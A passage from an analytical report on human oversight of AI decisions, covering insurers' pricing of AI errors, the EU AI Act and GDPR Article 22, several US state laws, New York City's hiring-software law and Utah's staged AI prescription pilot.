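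The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that insurers sometimes required specific controls, including multi-factor authentication. They complain that insurers struggled to tell which controls mattered most and whether customers maintained them. A company that turns on multi-factor authentication but misses some old accounts can give the same questionnaire answers as one that covers every account. There is a fair case that insurers helped spread some controls, but much less evidence that the controls reduced losses. Showing that would require comparing losses at similar companies before and after their insurers imposed a requirement.

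Human review seems likely to follow the same course. Insurers can easily put a requirement on a form that a person approve every decision, but companies can meet it with nominal review. A reply to Schwarcz and Wolff, published by LawAI and written by someone who works for AIUC, itself raises the possibility that outside verification will turn into box-ticking.

However, some AI errors may be easier to price than cyberattacks. Attackers change their methods when companies improve their defences, but a system that misreads photographs of leaks does not adapt to avoid detection. For the home insurer, an independent recheck of 3,000 files would cost about $12,000 and measure the errors its handlers miss. With $432,000 a year in expected payments at stake, an underwriter could easily afford that, but it could not spend $12,000 checking a law office that pays a premium of $5,000. Pricing based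 on review is therefore most plausible for large companies that make many similar decisions, provided the underwriter repeats the check when the model changes.

A fault in a shared model can also hit many of an insurer's customers at once. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system that passes an entire run of defective products before anybody notices. Insurers normally rely on their customers having accidents at different times. If they fear that thousands will claim in the same week, they may exclude AI from coverage or cap what they pay, however carefully any one customer reviews the AI's output.

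### The claims data that insurers lack

Doyle spoke of "very limited claim activity to date". But Rosanes reports that in a 2026 survey by Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said their customers had already had losses linked to AI. Both can be true, since a loss may never lead to a claim, and an insurer may record a claim as professional negligence without noting that AI was involved.

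The growth in AI-related lawsuits is a poor guide to what an unreviewed decision costs. These lawsuits rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to a Gallagher study that Carrier Management cites. But patents, copyright and personal rights such as privacy each accounted for a tenth or more of the cases, and a claims handler could not have prevented most such disputes.

An underwriter that wanted to base premiums on human review would need to know, for each loss, which model the deployer used, whether a person examined the output and for how long. It would also need the number of decisions that caused no loss, because it would charge very different premiums for ten bad decisions out of 1,000 and ten out of a million. Public reports contain little of this information. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that companies have strong reasons to hide their failures, and that cyber insurers sometimes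 avoided collecting details that plaintiffs could later use against policyholders.

Even good records would take time to become useful. Suppose an underwriter covers 200 deployers that review and 200 that do not, and that review prevents 60% of serious losses. If one in ten of the deployers that do not review has such a loss each year, the underwriter can expect 20 claims a year from them and eight from those that do, which is just enough to suggest that review works. If the rate is one in 100, the underwriter would need ten years to collect as many claims, and its customers would have replaced their AI systems several times by then. Insurers could collect enough claims sooner by pooling their records, as they have long done for other risks. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that the data will improve unless regulators require companies to report the harm their AI does.

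## Whether laws requiring human oversight hold

Legislators can require human review without waiting for courts or insurers to make AI errors more expensive. The European Union and several American states have passed laws requiring it for some decisions. Such a law can protect careful firms from careless rivals, but only if it applies to those rivals too and someone can tell whether a reviewer examined a decision or just signed off on it.

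### How a shared duty changes the calculation

In the earlier example of two home insurers that each bear 80% of the harm (*s* = 0.8), each gained $40,000 a year by dropping review, whatever the other did. Yet both would have earned $80,000 more if both had kept it. A law that makes both of them review claims solves this problem. Neither insurer can then lose customers to a faster competitor, so the wait no longer costs either one $1.20 a claim. Both should welcome the law, and an expected penalty of just over $40,000 a year would be enough to make them obey.

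The law is much harder to enforce if each insurer bears only half the harm. Review then saves an insurer $3 a claim but costs it $4, so the insurer loses $100,000 a year by reviewing, even when its rival also reviews. An insurer that quietly stopped would avoid that loss and win $120,000 of business from its slower rival. If the regulator had a 10% chance of catching it each year, the fine would have to exceed $2.2 million to deter it, compared with $400,000 for an insurer that bears 80% of the harm.

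A legal duty shared by competing firms removes the competitive disadvantage of human review, but it doesn't make review profitable for a firm that bears little of the harm review would prevent. The duty also fails if some competitors are exempt, or if all of them can comply by reviewing in name only. New York's private garages all had the same legal duty to test cars, but competition from nearby rivals still made them more lenient.

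### What the EU AI Act asks

The EU's AI Act puts its main oversight duties on "high-risk" systems. These include many systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan, as well as systems that price life and health insurance. Systems that settle home-insurance claims are not included, so the home insurer's claims desk would probably fall outside these duties.

The developer, which the Act calls the provider, has to design the system so that people can oversee it. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that these people be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, override a result and stop the system. For certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions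 for police and border authorities.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people who have the competence, training, authority and "necessary support". The deployer must also monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk. But it may decide how to organise its own staff and resources to carry out the oversight measures the developer has specified.

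Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a minimum catch rate. A bank could assign a well-trained credit officer with full authority to overturn refusals, then give that officer 400 files an hour. A regulator could argue that the officer lacked the necessary support, but it would need evidence of how the work was done. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies often assume an organisational chart is enough to prove oversight.

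A deployer that breaches Article 26 of the EU AI Act can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms the limit is whichever is lower, so a firm with €10 million in turnover would risk at most €300,000. The lower limit protects small firms from ruinous fines, but it may also leave some of them with little to fear if inspections are rare.

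### The delay to the high-risk duties

These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of certain regulated products. The regulation did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

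The reasons lawmakers gave were that the technical standards companies would use to comply were late, and that many countries were late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes that those authorities still received their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, so any country that has set one up can begin enforcing the duties already in force.

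The regulation also has a grace period that could give competitors different duties. If a high-risk system was on the market before the new start date, the Act's duties apply to it only after a significant change in its design. The exemption covers the whole model, so a developer that sold one copy in November 2027 can go on selling identical copies afterwards. (Developers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.)

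Suppose one bank uses a credit-scoring system from 2027 and its competitor buys a newly designed one in 2028. Only the competitor has to provide human oversight under Article 26. If the newer system makes fewer mistakes, the law will require more review of the system with the lower error rate, *p*. Frequent updates may soon end the exemption for many older AI systems, but that depends on which updates count as significant.

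The regulation also weakened a related duty. Companies previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who worked with AI knew enough about it. They now have to take measures to support that knowledge, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### When a reviewer takes the firm outside the rule

Some laws apply only to decisions made without a person. These laws can reward a company for adding a reviewer who does nothing but sign, because the signature exempts the decision.

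Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is the best-known legal requirement for human oversight. It restricts decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Companies may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. One of the GDPR's examples of such a decision is the refusal of an online credit application, as the EU's highest court noted in its judgment on the German credit bureau SCHUFA (CJEU, 2023).

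Suppose a similar rule applies to the home insurer, which bears half the harm from its errors. It can have a handler sign each decision without reading it, for $1 a claim. It can automate the decisions openly and pay $2.40 a claim for notices, explanations and appeals, which correct 30% of the errors. Or it can keep full review for $4 a claim.

| Insurer's choice | Cost per claim | Harm prevented | Insurer's net cost | Society's net gain |
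|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature without reading | $1.00 | $0.50 | $0.75 | −$0.50 |
| Open automation with appeals | $2.40 | $3.00 | $0.90 | $0.60 |
| Full review | $4.00 | $6.00 | $1.00 | $2.00 |

The insurer's order of preference is the reverse of society's. If the regulator refused to count a signature as human involvement, the insurer would choose open automation. It would choose full review only if the law specifically required it. The assumption about appeals is generous, since few patients appeal when a health insurer refuses coverage.

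The EU's data protection regulators say in their guidance that a company can't escape Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected Uber's defence that its staff had reviewed automated decisions to deactivate drivers, because Uber had not shown that the staff's involvement was much more than symbolic.

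The SCHUFA judgment ruled out another way to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR. SCHUFA calculated credit scores, and lenders used them to decide whether to grant loans. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* describes the earlier view that a human reviewer at the lender kept the decision outside Article 22, even if the reviewer usually followed the score. The court held that the score itself is an automated decision when the lender relies on it heavily. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* presents the ruling as an answer to the long-standing worry that "light touch" human involvement would be enough to avoid the rule.

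A company that adds a reviewer in name only takes a real legal risk in Europe. But a regulator or customer has to find out what the reviewer actually does, and Uber's drivers had to go to court to do so. Nominal review also matters under the AI Act, which exempts some listed systems from its high-risk category if they do only preparatory or narrow tasks. Bauer reports that the Commission's draft guidelines would not let a company avoid that category by adding a person who can't in practice overturn the output.

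### Proposals to relax the GDPR

The European Commission proposed broader changes to digital law in November 2025, separately from the AI Act delay, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The digital-rights group EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal would stop treating Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions. Under the proposal, companies could have called an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. By spring 2026, a draft by the member states had dropped this change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*.

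The United Kingdom has already relaxed its limits on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, companies can automate most decisions that significantly affect people if they tell those people, let them contest the result and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information such as health data. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", which makes explicit that a token review doesn't count as human involvement.

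This relaxation could lead firms to drop useful review, but it also reduces the incentive to fake it. If the relaxation cut the cost of open automation in the example from $2.40 to $2 a claim, the insurer's net cost would fall to 50 cents, less than the 75 cents for empty signatures. Society would then gain $1 a claim instead of losing 50 cents. A strict rule that firms evade can therefore be worse than a looser one they follow, though customers are worse off if a firm that was doing full review switches to appeals.

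### California's rules for employers

California's privacy agency has a rule structured like Article 22. From January 2027, companies that use automated technology for significant decisions, such as hiring or lending, must give people notice and, in many cases, a way to opt out. The rule applies when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. An untrained employee who clicks "approve" wouldn't count as human involvement, because the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision.

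A second law, California's SB 947, deals with dismissals and discipline at work. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. He had vetoed its predecessor, SB 7, in 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026).

Under the bill text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies "primarily" on one, a person must corroborate the decision with relevant information, such as personnel files, the employee's work, witness interviews or the data behind the system's output. If the person can't corroborate the output or finds it misleading, the employer can't use it. The employer must also tell the worker that it relied primarily on the system and that a person reviewed the decision.

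The verification requirement in California's No Robo Bosses Act became weaker as the bill moved through the legislature. The California State Senate's *CA Senate Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026) describes "independent verification", but its *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), from August, mentions only "verification". The final law does not require the reviewer to be independent of the manager who wants the dismissal, or to examine evidence the system didn't use.

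An employer could avoid the corroboration and notice requirements by claiming that the software's score was only one factor. The law partly addresses this by shifting the burden of proof. Once the officials bringing a case show that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer has to prove that it either didn't rely primarily on the system or followed the rules. This gives the employer a reason to keep records of what the reviewer did, which most of the other laws don't do.

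The penalty is small, at $500 per violation. If corroborating a dismissal takes two hours of a manager's time at $50 an hour, an employer that thought only about the penalty would comply when it expected to be caught more than 20% of the time. California's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can also sue for damages, including punitive damages, and legal fees, which could cost an employer much more. But the law itself doesn't provide for workers to sue, so that risk depends on how often officials bring cases. Snape (2026) reports in *California's new AI restrictions raise fresh questions for EPLI* that the new limits are also making insurers pay more attention to human oversight when they cover employers.

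### Colorado's retreat

Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024. It would have required deployers to manage the risk of discrimination in areas such as employment, lending and insurance. They would also have had to offer an appeal after an adverse decision, with human review where technically feasible. The legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026, then replaced the law before it took effect. The new law is narrower, begins in January 2027 and keeps a right to human review after some adverse decisions.

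Colorado and the EU both delayed their human oversight requirements shortly before companies had to comply. A firm that hired reviewers early to prepare for either law paid for them while its competitors waited. After two such delays, firms have less reason to prepare for the next deadline.

### Doctors and health-insurance denials

Several American states have written narrower rules for health insurance. California's 2024 Physicians Make Decisions Act bars insurers from using AI to deny care as medically unnecessary unless a qualified doctor or other licensed professional makes the decision. Since mid-2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent medical judgment. Texas goes further for some reviews and bars automated systems from making adverse decisions, even in part.

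These laws require that a person make any decision to deny care, but they generally let a machine approve it. Human review therefore focuses on denials, where it can catch the errors that insurers have the least reason to catch themselves. If a doctor's review costs $12.50, an insurer that obeys the law would also have no reason to deny a claim worth less than that.

A rule that a doctor must make the decision might not have changed much at Cigna, where doctors already signed the denials in batches. Arizona's requirement for individual review is more useful because it makes batch approval hard to defend. Regulators could enforce it by asking insurers how long their doctors spent on each file. But at UnitedHealth, the reported pressure came from targets for how long patients stayed, and a doctor could spend ten minutes on a file and still feel bound by the target.

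*Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026), a release from the California governor's office, describes a new law that lets doctors and other licensed staff use their own judgment when an AI tool is involved in patient care. This protects reviewers' authority, but having too little time to review is a separate problem.

### Compliance with New York City's hiring law

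New York City's Local Law 144 provides the best evidence of what happens when employers can decide whether an AI law applies to them. The law, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces an employer's judgment in hiring or promotion. Employers that use it must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The law doesn't require human review, but employers can argue that human review exempts them.

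The city's rules cover software only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer whose recruiters look at the score alongside a CV can say that none of these applies.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as job applicants would. The students found 18 audit reports, from fewer than 5% of the employers, and 13 notices to applicants.

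Not all of the 95% necessarily broke the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have concluded that their recruiters' involvement put them outside the rules. The researchers couldn't tell these employers from ones that ignored the law, so they called the result "null compliance". An employer with a bad audit could also avoid publishing it by deciding that the law didn't apply.

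In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its law on hiring software. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The city had relied mainly on complaints, which applicants are unlikely to make if they don't know that software ranked them.

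A law on human review would probably be even harder to enforce in this way. Anyone can check whether an audit is on a website, but only the company and its staff can see how long a reviewer spends on a decision. The study therefore suggests that lawmakers should require every user of a system to file a short report, even those who claim an exemption, so that failing to file is itself a violation.

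### A model of promises to keep people capable

Article 14 requires that a person be able to override a system, but outsiders can see only that the company chose and trained somebody. In a September 2026 model that starts from this problem, Bauer argues that a company could show customers that its human backup is real by promising to pay if the work fails. The promise costs a company less if its people catch more failures. The "penalties" in the model are these contractual payments, not regulators' fines.

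Because customers can't always prove a failure, the smallest workable promise, as a multiple of the loss, is

1 ÷ [θ × (1 − ξκ)]

where θ is the basic chance of proving a failure. The term ξκ measures how much that chance falls when the AI used to check the work shares a model, and therefore errors, with the AI that produced it. If θ is 0.5 and ξκ is 0.2, the company must promise 2.5 times the loss, or $1,250 for a $500 failure.

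Bauer assumes that companies write the largest promise the law could allow. A court then enforces the whole sum if it recognises human backup as a legitimate interest, and otherwise awards only the actual loss. It recognises that interest only if customers in the market really can distinguish companies by their promises. This makes the law depend on what people expect of it:

next expected multiple = 1 + λ × F(m)

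Here *m* is the multiple people now expect courts to enforce, or the most that companies can afford to pay if that is lower. F(m) is the share of cases in which a promise of that size works, and λ is the most that courts might add to the basic compensation. Suppose λ is 3. If people expect courts to enforce compensation only for the loss itself, no promise works, so F is 0 and the expected multiple stays at 1. If they expect a multiple of 4 and every promise works at that level, F is 1 and the expected multiple stays at 4.

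In Bauer's figures for England, the tipping point between these outcomes is about 1.77. If insurers withdrew AI cover for long enough, companies might be unable to pay even that much. Courts would then see no working market for human backup and stop enforcing the larger promises. The market wouldn't recover when insurance returned, because people would by then expect courts to award only the loss. A brief withdrawal would have no lasting effect. In the United States, where Bauer thinks courts allow only compensation, the better outcome isn't possible.

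The model is a useful warning that insurance exclusions could do lasting damage, but its central assumption has yet to be tested. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, knows of no court that has recognised human backup as a legitimate interest, and based the model's numbers on legal sources rather than estimating them from cases. A computer has checked the core of the mathematics, but that doesn't show that judges would respond to the market as the model assumes.

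Bauer also says that a regulator can verify human capability no better than a customer can, which seems too pessimistic. A regulator with inspection powers could plant errors in a company's queue and count how many the reviewers caught, which a customer can't do. If companies adopted Kasneci and Kasneci's proposal that people justify important decisions in their own words, the regulator could also read those justifications. Either method would cost money and might annoy the company, but neither requires a court to change its doctrine.

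### The case against mandates

A mandate can require review that costs more than the harm it prevents. When a better model cuts the home insurer's error rate to 1%, a $4 review prevents only $3 of harm. A law that still required it would waste $100,000 a year at this insurer. Legislators rarely revise laws as quickly as developers improve models. Reviewers in many experiments also missed most of the errors.

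The costs of an oversight law also fall more heavily on small companies. If legal advice, training and record-keeping cost $50,000 a year, that adds 50 cents a claim for an insurer with 100,000 claims a year, but $25 a claim for one with 2,000. The smaller insurer might stop using AI or leave the market. A law meant to protect careful firms from competition could then leave large firms with fewer small competitors.

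Objections to the burden of compliance have influenced legislation in the European Union and California. The European Parliament and Council acknowledged that complying with the AI Act had been more burdensome than expected. They simplified the paperwork for small and medium-sized developers and extended several of those developers' existing concessions to somewhat larger firms. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 because of compliance costs and potential penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

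Some mandates have these faults to a lesser degree. Article 14 lets oversight vary with a system's risk and autonomy, and SB 947 applies only to discipline and dismissal, where a mistake can leave someone without an income. Most of the cost of reviewing dismissals depends on how many there are, so small employers pay less in total. The objection is strongest against rules that require extensive documents from every firm or a person's approval for every low-risk decision. Exempting small firms altogether would create a different problem, because they are often the ones that can't pay for the harm they cause.

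### Utah's staged pilot

Utah is trying a way to reduce human review as evidence accumulates. In October 2026, it began a pilot that lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes the pilot's stages.

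| Stage | What a doctor does |
|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
| Up to the 500th patient | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After the 500th patient | Checks a weekly sample |

The state sets the pace, so the company can't skip a stage to keep up with a faster competitor. Reviewing prescriptions for a fixed number of patients is also cheap. If a doctor spent five minutes on each of the first 500 patients at $150 an hour, the review would cost $6,250, which even a small company could probably afford. A permanent duty to review every prescription would cost another $6,250 for every further 500 patients.

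The first stage can reveal only fairly common mistakes. If the system prescribed wrongly for 2% of patients, there would be about a 13% chance of seeing no errors in the first 100 patients. By the 500th patient, that chance would be close to zero. But a dangerous reaction that affects one patient in 10,000 would probably not appear in either stage. Missing such a reaction matters less for acne creams than it would for heart drugs, and the short list of treatments limits the harm.

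The doctor then has to detect any decline from the weekly sample. If the doctor checks 20 prescriptions a week and the error rate rises from 1% to 3%, the expected number of errors over ten weeks rises from two to six, which is enough to suggest a problem but not to prove one. If the company replaced the underlying model, the first 500 results would no longer be a reliable guide, so a state using this approach more widely would need to decide which updates require a company to return to the first stage.
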